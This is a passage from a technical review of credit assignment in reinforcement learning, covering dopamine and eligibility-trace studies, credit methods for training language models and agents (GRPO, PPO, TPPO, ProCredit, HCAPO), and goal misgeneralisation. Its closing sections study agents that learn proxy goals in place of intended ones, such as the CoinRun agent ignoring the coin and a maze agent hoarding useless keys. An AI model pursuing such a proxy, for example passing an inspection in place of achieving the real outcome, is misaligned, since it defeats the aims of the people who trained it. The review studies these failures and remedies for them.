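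The researchers then fitted nine models to the choices in three versions of the task, which marked the situations by position, sound or clip art. In all three, models with a trace fitted best. The best of the other models combined one-step learning with a learned map of the task. However, the best-fitting group included a three-step return and a policy gradient with full returns, neither of which has the usual fading trace. The result is therefore good evidence against pure one-step learning, but weaker evidence about how the trace fades.

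In an earlier study, *Short-term memory traces for action bias in human reinforcement learning*, Bogacz, McClure, Li and colleagues (2007) had people play a sequential money game in which the choice that paid most immediately was worse in the long run. The time between choices significantly affected how well people played, and a TD model whose eligibility traces lasted across several choices accounted for this effect.

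If the trace fades with clock time, longer pauses between steps should make learning harder. *What to Choose Next* lengthened the pauses in a similar task with images, and concluded that the human trace fades with the number of decisions instead, as it does in most algorithms. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a fixed chemical window of 2 seconds, unless people keep the earlier steps in mind during the pauses.

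People can also assign credit by working out what caused an outcome. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, participants sometimes did not know which of two lotteries had produced their reward until they received more information. They then gave more credit to the lottery they inferred was responsible. The researchers also fitted models with fading traces to check whether recency alone could produce the same pattern.

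How precisely people credit an outcome to its source varies with the task. Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall, in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, had 28 people invest money with four partners and, in a matched game, with four slot machines. The same partner or machine came back 1 to 15 trials later, with others in between. In the slot-machine game, irrelevant recent results from other machines had a weak influence on people's bets. There was no such influence in the game with partners. Credit assignment averaged 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines, on a scale where 1 means that all credit goes to the right source. People whose prefrontal activity distinguished the partners or machines more clearly also assigned credit more precisely. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people can store an outcome with its source, whatever has happened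 in between.

### What dopamine signals

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. The cells fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted juice, the cells fired at the cue instead, and they paused if the juice failed to arrive. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out that the TD error behaves the same way.

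With one-step learning in the corridor, the TD error moves back one place with each success. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A Gradual Temporal Shift of Dopamine Responses Mirrors the Progression of Temporal Difference Error in Machine Learning*, found a similar shift in the dopamine responses of mice, from the time of the reward back towards the cue. Learning from full returns would not produce this gradual shift, because it raises all the estimates along the way equally, so the error jumps straight to the cue.

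Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, dispute the whole interpretation. They propose that animals learn by looking backwards from a reward. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, water follows it 50 times, and water never comes without the tone. The forward probability, that water follows a tone, is 50%, and the backward probability, that a tone preceded the water, is 100%. An animal that stores the backward probability needs to update it only when a reward comes. It can still calculate the forward probability by multiplying the backward one by the ratio of rewards to tones, here 50/100. The full algorithm also subtracts how often the tone would be present by chance. In their account, dopamine then conveys how strongly an event is causally tied to reward.

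In one test, mice received water at random times with no cue. A TD learner's prediction errors should shrink or stay about the same as it comes to expect water in that place. But the mice's dopamine responses to water grew with experience, as the backward-looking account predicts.

Defenders of TD learning reply that its predictions depend on what the animal treats as a situation, and that the wait between cues can count as one. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning*, taught mice that an odour predicted water and then gave extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less at the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour signalled the extra water, neither response changed. The first odour precedes a smaller share of all rewards in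 both cases, so the backward-looking model predicts a decline in both. A TD model predicts a decline only when the extra water is unsignalled. If water may come at any moment, waiting already has value, so the odour raises expectations by less. If a second odour signals the extra water, waiting has little value, and the first odour raises expectations about as much as before.

The spacing of rewards is harder for ordinary TD models. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration Between Rewards Controls the Rate of Behavioral and Dopaminergic Learning*, gave one group of mice a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward as another in the same total time. Both groups learned about equally much, so each widely spaced pairing taught about ten times as much. A TD learner with a fixed step size would learn roughly the same amount from each pairing. Older conditioning data follow a similar rule,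 in which the number of rewards an animal needs before it responds to a cue is

$$n \approx 300\,\frac{T}{I}$$

where T is the delay from cue to reward and I is the time between rewards. With a delay of 10 seconds, an animal would need about 30 rewards if they came every 100 seconds, and about 3 if they came every 1,000. Doubling both the delay and the spacing would change nothing, so a delay is long or short only by comparison with how often rewards come.

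Jeong and colleagues' algorithm accounts for this because rewards trigger the learning, and its memory of recent events can reach further back when rewards are rare. A TD learner could reproduce the result if its step size grew with the time between rewards, but the standard theory gives no reason why it should. Neither account yet explains all these experiments equally well. Both need some record of the recent past, but they differ in what the animal computes from it.

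### Several discount rates at once

Even if dopamine signals a TD error, the brain need not use a single γ. In *Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded individual dopamine cells in mice during two tasks. Some cells responded much less to a cue for distant reward than to a cue for near reward, while in others the difference was small. Cells that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other, which suggests that each cell has its own discount rate.

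Several rates together carry information that one rate loses. A critic with γ = 0.9 gives a reward of 5 after 30 steps a value of 0.21, which is also the value of a reward of 0.21 now. A second critic with γ = 0.99 gives the distant reward a value of 3.70. The ratio of the two estimates depends only on the delay:

$$\frac{0.212}{3.70} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.99}\right)^{D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \approx 30$$

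Knowing the delay, the agent can work out that the reward is 5. It could then apply whatever weighting of time suits the task.

### From seconds to steps

The animal experiments support the proximity claim for single acts such as a poke or a peck, but they give less support to shard theory's 30-second rule. In behaviour, strengthening falls off gradually as the delay grows. The window at the striatal synapse is much shorter than 30 seconds, and signals or inference can carry credit over much longer gaps. None of the experiments tests the rule's other half, the subtraction of whatever was already active, or measures how much a reward strengthens an intention that lasted through the whole delay.

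An artificial learner's trace is multiplied by γλ at each step, and the designer chooses both γλ and the length of the step. The trace therefore need not fade within seconds, as an animal's chemical flag must. To match a rat's trace with steps of Δ seconds, γλ must be e^(−kΔ). For the control rats, that is 0.39 with steps of one second and 0.99 with steps of a hundredth of a second. With undiscounted full returns, γλ is 1 and credit doesn't fade.

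An artificial learner can acquire long sequences of behaviour even when credit fades quickly. Schulman and colleagues' two-legged robot learned to run with frequent rewards and a critic, although credit faded at about 4.6 per second (γ = 0.995, λ = 0.96), slightly faster than in the hyperactive rats.

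## How language-model training divides credit among tokens and turns

A language model in training usually receives one reward for a whole answer, whereas the two-legged robot received one every hundredth of a second. The model writes its answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a long piece of mathematical reasoning can take thousands of them. Each token is a decision, and the situation in which the model makes it is the question plus everything written so far. Adding the new token to that text gives the next situation. When the answer to a mathematics problem is complete, a program typically compares its result with the known solution and returns an outcome reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

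Answers have a finite length, so designers usually set the discount factor γ to 1. Yang and colleagues add that nearly all methods for language models estimate credit from full returns, and that methods without a critic dominate current practice.

### The same credit for every token

The best-known method without a critic is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the group's average reward takes the place of the critic's estimate. If answer i has the reward R_i, every token in it gets the credit

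$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a right answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO gives the first token of a right answer as much credit as the last, even if thousands of tokens separate it from the reward. The simplest form of the proximity claim, that a single success gives more credit to decisions closer to the reward, is therefore false for GRPO. An intention also gains more from lasting longer under GRPO than it does with a fading trace. If a plan helps to choose all 1,000 tokens of a right answer, the computations behind it get 1,000 times as much credit as those behind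 a habit that affects only the last token, again assuming that both affect each token equally strongly.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether or not the token helped. If a model makes a false start, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO strengthens the false start along with the correction. It also weakens nine sound steps when a mistake in the tenth makes the answer wrong. These errors average out only over many answers.

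Equal credit also does not produce equal changes. As with the two doors, the more probable a choice already was, the less an update moves it. Updates therefore mainly affect choices where the model had several plausible options, wherever they come in the answer. Some of these choices change the course of the reasoning, while others change only the wording.

The group's average is a poor baseline late in an answer because it estimates the chance of success from the question alone. A model that has nearly finished a sound proof may be almost certain to succeed. A poor baseline leaves the average update essentially unchanged but makes individual updates noisier. VinePPO estimates the chance of success at intermediate points by generating several continuations from each. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that this needs far more computation.

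### Dividing by the length of the answer

Credit can still depend on how long an answer is. In the standard formula, which Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) give in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers in the group. Each token's credit is therefore divided by the length of its own answer. With the group of eight, this gives:

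| Answer | Credit per token | After division by length |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 1.73 | 0.0087 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.73 | 0.00087 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0029 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00029 |

All tokens within one answer still count equally. But a token in the short right answer gets ten times the push of a token in the long right one, and a token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short wrong one. If an approach always produces short answers, or always long ones, and succeeds as often as the group as a whole, its pushes and penalties cancel on average. Here a quarter of the answers are right, so the average push per token, 0.25 × 0.0087, equals the average penalty, 0.75 × 0.0029.

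The pushes do not cancel when length is correlated with success. Suppose the model's opening token commits it to one of two approaches, each right a quarter of the time. With the first, right answers are 200 tokens long and wrong answers are 2,000. With the second, right answers are 2,000 tokens long and wrong answers are 200. The average push on the opening token is then about 0.002 for the first approach and −0.002 for the second. Both approaches earn the same average reward, so this preference for short right answers and long wrong ones comes entirely from the division by length.

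Other implementations average over all the tokens in a batch, as Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do in *ProCredit*, so every token has the same weight before its credit is applied, regardless of the length of its answer.

### Reward decay over long answers

PPO has a critic, and its users commonly combine it with generalised advantage estimation at λ = 0.95. They took this value from robot control and video games, where rewards accumulate along the way and make returns noisy. If the critic predicts nothing, λ = 0.95 scales a reward at the end of an answer by about 0.006 for a token 100 places earlier and by about 5 × 10⁻²³ for a token 1,000 places earlier. The early tokens of a long answer then get practically no credit from the reward itself, so any credit they get must come from changes in the critic's estimates.

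Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, tried this set-up while training a 32-billion-parameter language model to reason at length about competition mathematics. As soon as training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. They traced the shortening mainly to the critic's starting point rather than to reward decay.

Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network that has learned to score complete answers. This network tends to score unfinished text low, so its estimates rise as an answer grows, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Each rise counts as a positive TD error. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token, a token with at least 100 others still to come receives about 0.02 of undeserved credit at λ = 0.95, even though almost none of the final reward reaches it. A token near the end receives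 less undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens did receive more credit, and they conclude that this bias made the model cut its answers short. That causal link is an inference, but the shortening no longer occurred once they had corrected the critic.

The remedy has two parts. Before the main training, Yuan and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained the critic on the full returns of its answers. During the main training, they kept λ at 1 for the critic, so that reward reached its estimates for early tokens undiminished, and used a separate, lower λ for the policy's credit. They tested the models on recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the models solved these percentages at the first attempt:

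| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to the timing of credit. With λ = 1 for the policy, the reward reaches every token in full, but that run scored lowest of the four with a pretrained critic. At λ = 0.99, only 0.004 per cent of the reward directly reaches a token 1,000 places from the end, yet the score was 12.5 points higher. This fits the earlier proof that, with an accurate critic, a higher λ only adds noise.

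It is less clear how much decay harms the critic's own training. Yuan and colleagues also report a run with a pretrained critic but no separate settings for λ, and its AIME score is also 29.4. Several of its other scores match those of the run with λ = 1 throughout, so the two may be the same run. If they are, the published comparison does not show how a pretrained critic would perform with λ = 0.95 for both the policy and the critic. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any critic can be used to calculate the policy's credit without adding bias, but as the corridor example showed, this can fail when λ is below 1 and the critic is inaccurate.

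With the limit raised to about 16,000 tokens, the corrected PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. GRPO was slightly ahead, 49.4 to 48.8, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that was not the main target of training.

### Whether the critic notices a mistake

The critic matters even when the policy uses full returns. With γ = λ = 1 and a single outcome reward R, the credit for token t is R − V(s_t). Since R is the same for the whole answer, the credit of neighbouring tokens differs only by the change in the critic's estimate:

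$$\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A token that improves the chance of success should therefore get more credit than the next one, and a token that spoils the answer should get less. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary PPO critic gets the direction of these changes right. At five stages of training, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions. The researchers cut each answer at nine points and had the model write 128 continuations from each cut to count how often it succeeded from there.

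The critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured chance of success from one cut to the next 50.34 per cent of the time at the first stage and 45.91 per cent at the last, which is no better than chance. In one answer, the model wrote a correct line and then falsely claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. Its measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. PPO can in principle give good steps more credit than bad ones, but with a critic like this it assigns those differences in credit almost at random.

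Wang and colleagues start their repair from Bayes' rule. Each new token is a piece of evidence about whether the answer will succeed, and it changes the odds of success by a simple factor:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} \cdot \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

If the chance of success is 0.5 and the next token is three times as common in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the chance rises to 0.75. In logarithms, the factors become terms in a sum. Their critic, which they call TPPO for tracking-value PPO, uses this structure. It produces one number f for each position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total to a probability:

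$$V(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An ordinary critic estimates each unfinished answer from scratch, whereas in TPPO the effect of a mistake stays in the total unless later tokens cancel it. TPPO's critic still learns only from final outcomes, and its numbers may not match the true factors.

On seven sets of mathematics problems, TPPO averaged 41.6 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 45.9 with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6 and 37.5 for PPO and 35.4 and 38.5 for GRPO. Tracking improved less. When Wang and colleagues held the language model fixed and trained both critics with the same loss function, TPPO's critic was right about the direction 52.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary critic 50.7 per cent. In full training the gap widened to between 3.9 and 6.8 percentage points.

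Better tracking is therefore probably not the only reason for the higher scores. TPPO's estimates were also closer to the measured chance of success at every point in the answer, which reduces noise in all the credit. TPPO also depended heavily on its loss function, which is suited to predicting probabilities. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with squared error, training deteriorated early.

### Traces that favour early tokens

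Parthasarathi and colleagues wanted the benefit of eligibility traces without the memory and effort that a critic requires. Their method, GRPO-λ, keeps a trace for the policy. Each token's gradient enters the trace with a weight of 1 and fades by γλ at every later token. A standard trace would then be multiplied by the current TD error. GRPO has no critic and so no TD errors, and GRPO-λ uses the credit of the whole answer, A, at every token instead:

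$$\hat g = \sum_{t} A \sum_{l=0}^{t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-l}\mid s_{t-l})$$

This substitution reverses the usual effect of a trace. At any one token, the trace favours recent tokens. But the credit now arrives at every position, and an early token's trace is present for far more of these arrivals than a late token's. If n tokens remain, counting the token itself, and γ = 1, its total weight is

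$$1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{n-1} = \frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}$$

For a right answer with A = 1, and leaving aside the division by length, λ = 0.99 gives:

| Tokens remaining, counting this one | PPO with a critic at 0 | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1 | 100 |

Under these methods, the first token of a long answer gets about a hundred times the weight of the last, although papers describe the methods as based on recency. A second version, which Parthasarathi and colleagues call "both", also keeps the weight of the earliest tokens near 1 in every trace, so the first of 1,000 tokens gets a total weight of 1,000.

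They trust early tokens because they consider GRPO's baseline most accurate there. They argue that the group's average exceeds the true value at a later token by at most the probability that the answer would already have ended. This bound holds on average over the answers the model might have written by that point, but in a particular answer, an early mistake can remove most of the chance of success at once.

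They compared GRPO-λ with GRPO on four models, trained on several collections of mathematics problems and tested on five others. It raised average accuracy on all four:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA, 3 billion | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The "both" version always did better than GRPO during training and sometimes better than the standard GRPO-λ. Its weights also make the gradients larger, and Parthasarathi and colleagues had to limit negative credit to −0.1 to keep training stable. The gains may come partly from larger updates and milder penalties as well as from the emphasis on early tokens.

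Mou and colleagues provide a partial check because they tested GRPO-λ without that limit. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right. By this measure, GRPO-λ scored higher on average than GRPO for a model with 4 billion parameters, but lower for one with 8 billion and slightly lower for one with 1.7 billion.

The GRPO-λ paper attributes part of the difficulty to clipping, which in PPO and GRPO stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set amount since the model wrote the answers. GRPO-λ applies this limit to the weighted history of the whole answer, which discards more updates. If an early token has reached its limit, it also loses the credit it would have received through later tokens.

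Their own method, the selective successor trace, applies the limit at the later token, so a later token within its limit can pass credit back to an earlier one outside its limit. Only the fifth of tokens in each answer with the highest entropy can receive this extra credit. These are the tokens where the model's probabilities were spread most evenly over the alternatives. With λ = 0.9, a selected token far from the end has up to ten times the weight of an unselected one.

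Average scores were 1.8 points higher than with GRPO for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points higher for the 4-billion-parameter model. When Mou and colleagues selected the same share of tokens at random, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.1 instead of 64.7, so entropy seems to be a useful guide to which decisions matter. Results varied between tests, however. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 46.6 to 49.2, but its score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 69.6 to 58.6.

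The answers also shortened more than under GRPO or GRPO-λ. Mou and colleagues suspect that unhelpful tokens accumulate towards the end of long answers. If so, GRPO strengthens those tokens whenever the answer is right, while the traces in their method put most of the weight on earlier decisions, which may reduce digressions. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately, but it fits the results for GSPO, which also treats all tokens alike and whose answers stayed about as long as GRPO's.

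### Credit for turns

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools such as calendars, databases and web browsers. An agent writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. Each command and its result make up one turn. Training usually still gives one reward at the end of the run. Under GRPO, every turn in a successful run gets the same credit, whether it completed half the task or only looked something up.

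Ma and colleagues developed ProCredit to distinguish between turns. In one of their examples, the user wants a wake-up alarm set for 6:00 and two other alarms switched off. Three automatic checks decide whether the agent has succeeded. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn of training instead of only at the end. If Φ_t is the share of checks passed after turn t, the reward for that turn is

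$$r_t = 0.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

With γ = 1, the return at turn t is the outcome reward plus half the progress still to come. ProCredit subtracts the average return over all turns in all attempts at the task, and then adds a GRPO-style credit for the attempt as a whole. Suppose the agent reads the list of alarms, changes the time, switches off one alarm and then wrongly declares that it has finished:

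| Turn | Reward | Return from this turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the list | 0 | 0.333 |
| Changes the time | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Switches off one alarm | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Declares the task complete | 0 | 0 |

GRPO would treat this attempt the same as one that changed nothing, because both failed. ProCredit ranks it higher and gives the least credit to the premature declaration. Reading the list passes no check, but it gets as much credit as changing the time because all the progress came after it. As long as no progress is lost, a turn never gets more credit than the turns before it.

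Ma and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, and tested them on 168 tasks in applications they had seen in training. They ran the method with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. These are the percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 |
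| 9 billion | 72.8 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 65.1 | 78.7 |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3 points for the smallest model and by about 10 and 13 points for the two larger ones. For the larger models, discounting lowered completion enough that ProCredit fell below GRPO. The smallest model's gain is uncertain because scores varied by a few points between training runs.

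Discounting does this damage by giving less credit to longer successful runs, which Ma and colleagues call a length tax. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful 10-turn run gets 0.95⁹ = 0.63 of the outcome reward, but the first turn of a successful 30-turn run gets 0.95²⁹ = 0.23. When every attempt at a task succeeds, the shortest almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. With discounting, runs were 9 per cent shorter than GRPO's for the smallest model and 20 per cent shorter for the middle one. Most of the lost tasks were of medium or high difficulty, where the agent needed the extra turns.

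Restoring the dropped γ^t factor would not remove the penalty on long runs. Every turn of a run would then receive the same fraction of the outcome reward, but that fraction would still be 0.63 for the short run and 0.23 for the long one. The preference for short runs comes from the discounted objective itself. A designer who only wants the task completed has no reason to include that preference, and a fixed maximum number of turns keeps the return finite without discounting.

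The gain from ProCredit depends on when it gives credit for progress. Ma and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that added the final share of passed checks to each attempt's score. This version had the same information about overall progress but spread the credit evenly over the turns, and it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. Spreading each turn's reward gradually over its tokens did not help either. Completion dropped to 63.2 per cent for the smallest model and barely changed for the largest. The checks do not measure which words within a turn mattered, so dividing the reward more finely adds no information.

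### Judging actions in hindsight

ProCredit requires checks that give meaningful results partway through a task. If all the checks pass together on the last turn, every turn gets the same credit again. Ma and colleagues describe several other ways to assign credit to turns. GiGPO compares what followed when different attempts reached the same state, so it works only where states recur. Turn-PPO trains a critic for turns, and its credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. MT-GRPO relies on rewards that designers write by hand for each environment.

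Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself as the judge. Their method, HCAPO, builds on Hindsight Credit Assignment, which asks how much more probable an action becomes once one knows the outcome. Earlier versions had to train a separate network for this. HCAPO shows the language model the successful final state and measures how probable the model then finds each action the agent took. The credit for an action is its return multiplied by

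$$\rho_t = \frac{p(a_t \mid s_t, \text{outcome})}{\text{average of this probability over the run}}$$

where HCAPO measures the probability per token and keeps the ratio within fixed limits. It adds the result to the usual GRPO credit. In successful runs, it also sets negative hindsight credit to 0, so that a poor judgement cannot weaken an action that may have helped.

The denominator differs substantially from the one in the original theory, which is the action's probability before the outcome was known. Suppose an agent opens a search page, which has a probability of 0.95 with or without knowledge of the outcome. It then picks an unusual product, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 given that the purchase succeeded.

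| Action | Probability beforehand | Probability in hindsight | Original ratio | HCAPO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the search page | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Picks the unusual product | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.69 |

The original ratio gives most credit to the action that becomes more probable once the outcome is known, while HCAPO's ratio gives most to the routine step. Tan and colleagues justify the average as a substitute for the action's earlier probability, which is hard to calculate when an action can be any string of text. The substitute works only if the actions in a run had similar probabilities to begin with. If they did not, HCAPO may partly reward the agent for actions the model was already likely to take.

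With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO nevertheless raised success from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Sharing credit between adjacent steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9 per cent. In a household task, several steps in a row may all be necessary, so a judge that singles out one of them can leave the others with too little credit.

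## Proxies close to reward that are learned in place of distant outcomes

Dividing credit well helps an agent earn reward, but it does not determine what the agent will pursue. In the corridor, for example, the agent may head for the green lamp at place 10 instead of the far end.

An agent can come to pursue the lamp in two ways. In goal misgeneralisation, the designer rewards the right outcome, reaching the far end, but the agent learns to pursue the lamp anyway. In reward misspecification, the designer gives the reward at the lamp, perhaps because checking the far end takes too long, so training rewards the proxy itself. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent's score on its training reward helps to tell the two apart. If the designer later moves the lamp behind a side door, an agent with a misgeneralised goal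 scores badly, while one with a misspecified reward still scores well because the reward moves with the lamp.

### When two goals produce the same training run

Suppose the lamp hangs at place 10 in every training episode, and a second designer, who only wants the agent to walk past lamps, gives a reward of 1 for that. Both agents meet the same situations and get the same rewards at the same moments. The learning rule computes its updates only from these, so the two runs produce identical networks if they also share their random choices, for any γ, λ or n and any critic. Whether the network ends up heading for lamps or for the far end depends on which goal it learns more easily, and no reward in the run can correct it.

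Only episodes that separate the lamp from the far end can do that. Even then, some proxies have an advantage. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Delay can matter indirectly, because an agent has few successes to learn from when the outcome is distant, but may see a nearby sign of progress many times per episode.

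### Coins, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still got to the end of the level competently but generally ignored the coin.

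In training, the agent reached the coin and the end of the level together, so delay did not cause this failure, and no setting of γ or λ could have given one more credit than the other. Moving right was useful from the first step, so what the agent learned was not a habit confined to the final steps. Another of their tests removed position as a clue. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour and not the shape.

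The critic in CoinRun learned its own proxy. Across 950 images from the game, its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. A critic can therefore predict reward well in training and still learn the wrong goal.

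A third experiment comes closer to a proxy that precedes the reward. The agent collects keys in a maze to open chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

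Under the proximity claim, we would expect the agent to overvalue chests, since opening one immediately precedes the reward. Instead it valued keys, which come earlier, and sound credit assignment can explain why. Suppose the agent has an even chance of finding a particular key and, once it has the key, a 95 per cent chance of opening a chest worth 1. With an exact critic and γ = 1, picking up the key raises the value estimate from 0.475 to 0.95, a TD error of 0.475. Opening the chest produces a TD error of only 0.05. The key deserves nearly ten times the credit in these levels because keys are scarce, and valuing keys this highly becomes a mistake only in levels where chests are scarce instead.

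Keys would stay just as valuable if episodes were longer but had the same ratio of keys to chests, or if the reward for all the chests came at the end. Levels with surplus keys would help, but they might only weakly discourage the agent from collecting keys it doesn't need. Langosco and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, so a detour of 100 steps to fetch a useless key reduces the value of the next chest by about 10 per cent. With γ = 1 and plenty of time, the detour wouldn't reduce the return at all, so in this case a longer training horizon would make the unwanted habit harder to remove.

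### How much variety is enough

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent go for it much more often, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Variety helped less in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

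*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few such levels may not be enough. A level does not distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose a share α of training levels do distinguish them, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α in average return. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the policy that pursues the proxy.

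In the corridor, putting the lamp behind a side door in 1 per cent of training episodes lowers the lamp-seeking agent's average reward by 0.01 per episode. An engineer could easily mistake that for ordinary imperfection. If the lamp is behind a side door in every episode after training, the agent always fails. The theorem shows that this can happen, not how likely it is, so it doesn't conflict with the success in CoinRun of randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of training levels.

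The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what it could have achieved. That shortfall is its regret. If V(π; θ) is the return of policy π on level θ, the aim is to find

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\theta}\, \Big( \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) \Big)$$

A lamp-seeking agent has a regret of 1 whenever the lamp is behind a side door. A program that searches for high-regret episodes will keep producing these, even if they were rare at first, until the agent walks past the side door. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is within ε of the best return on every mixture of the available levels. In their grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced misgeneralised goals, while regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too.

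The guarantee requires levels that separate the goals and a reliable reward in those levels. Both are harder to provide for distant outcomes. Suppose the intended outcome is that a repaired bridge still stands after ten years, and the proxy is that it passes inspection. To separate them, an episode must include a bridge that passes inspection but falls within ten years, and it must either run until the fall or simulate it accurately.

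### Changing a goal after training

The obvious remedy for an agent that has learned the wrong goal is more training in levels that separate the goals, and this may not always require new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent using an algorithm called ACE that kept learning in levels with the coin moved, but received no reward information there. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the coin. Since it had no rewards in those levels to distinguish the coin from the wall, something in the algorithm must have led it to the coin.

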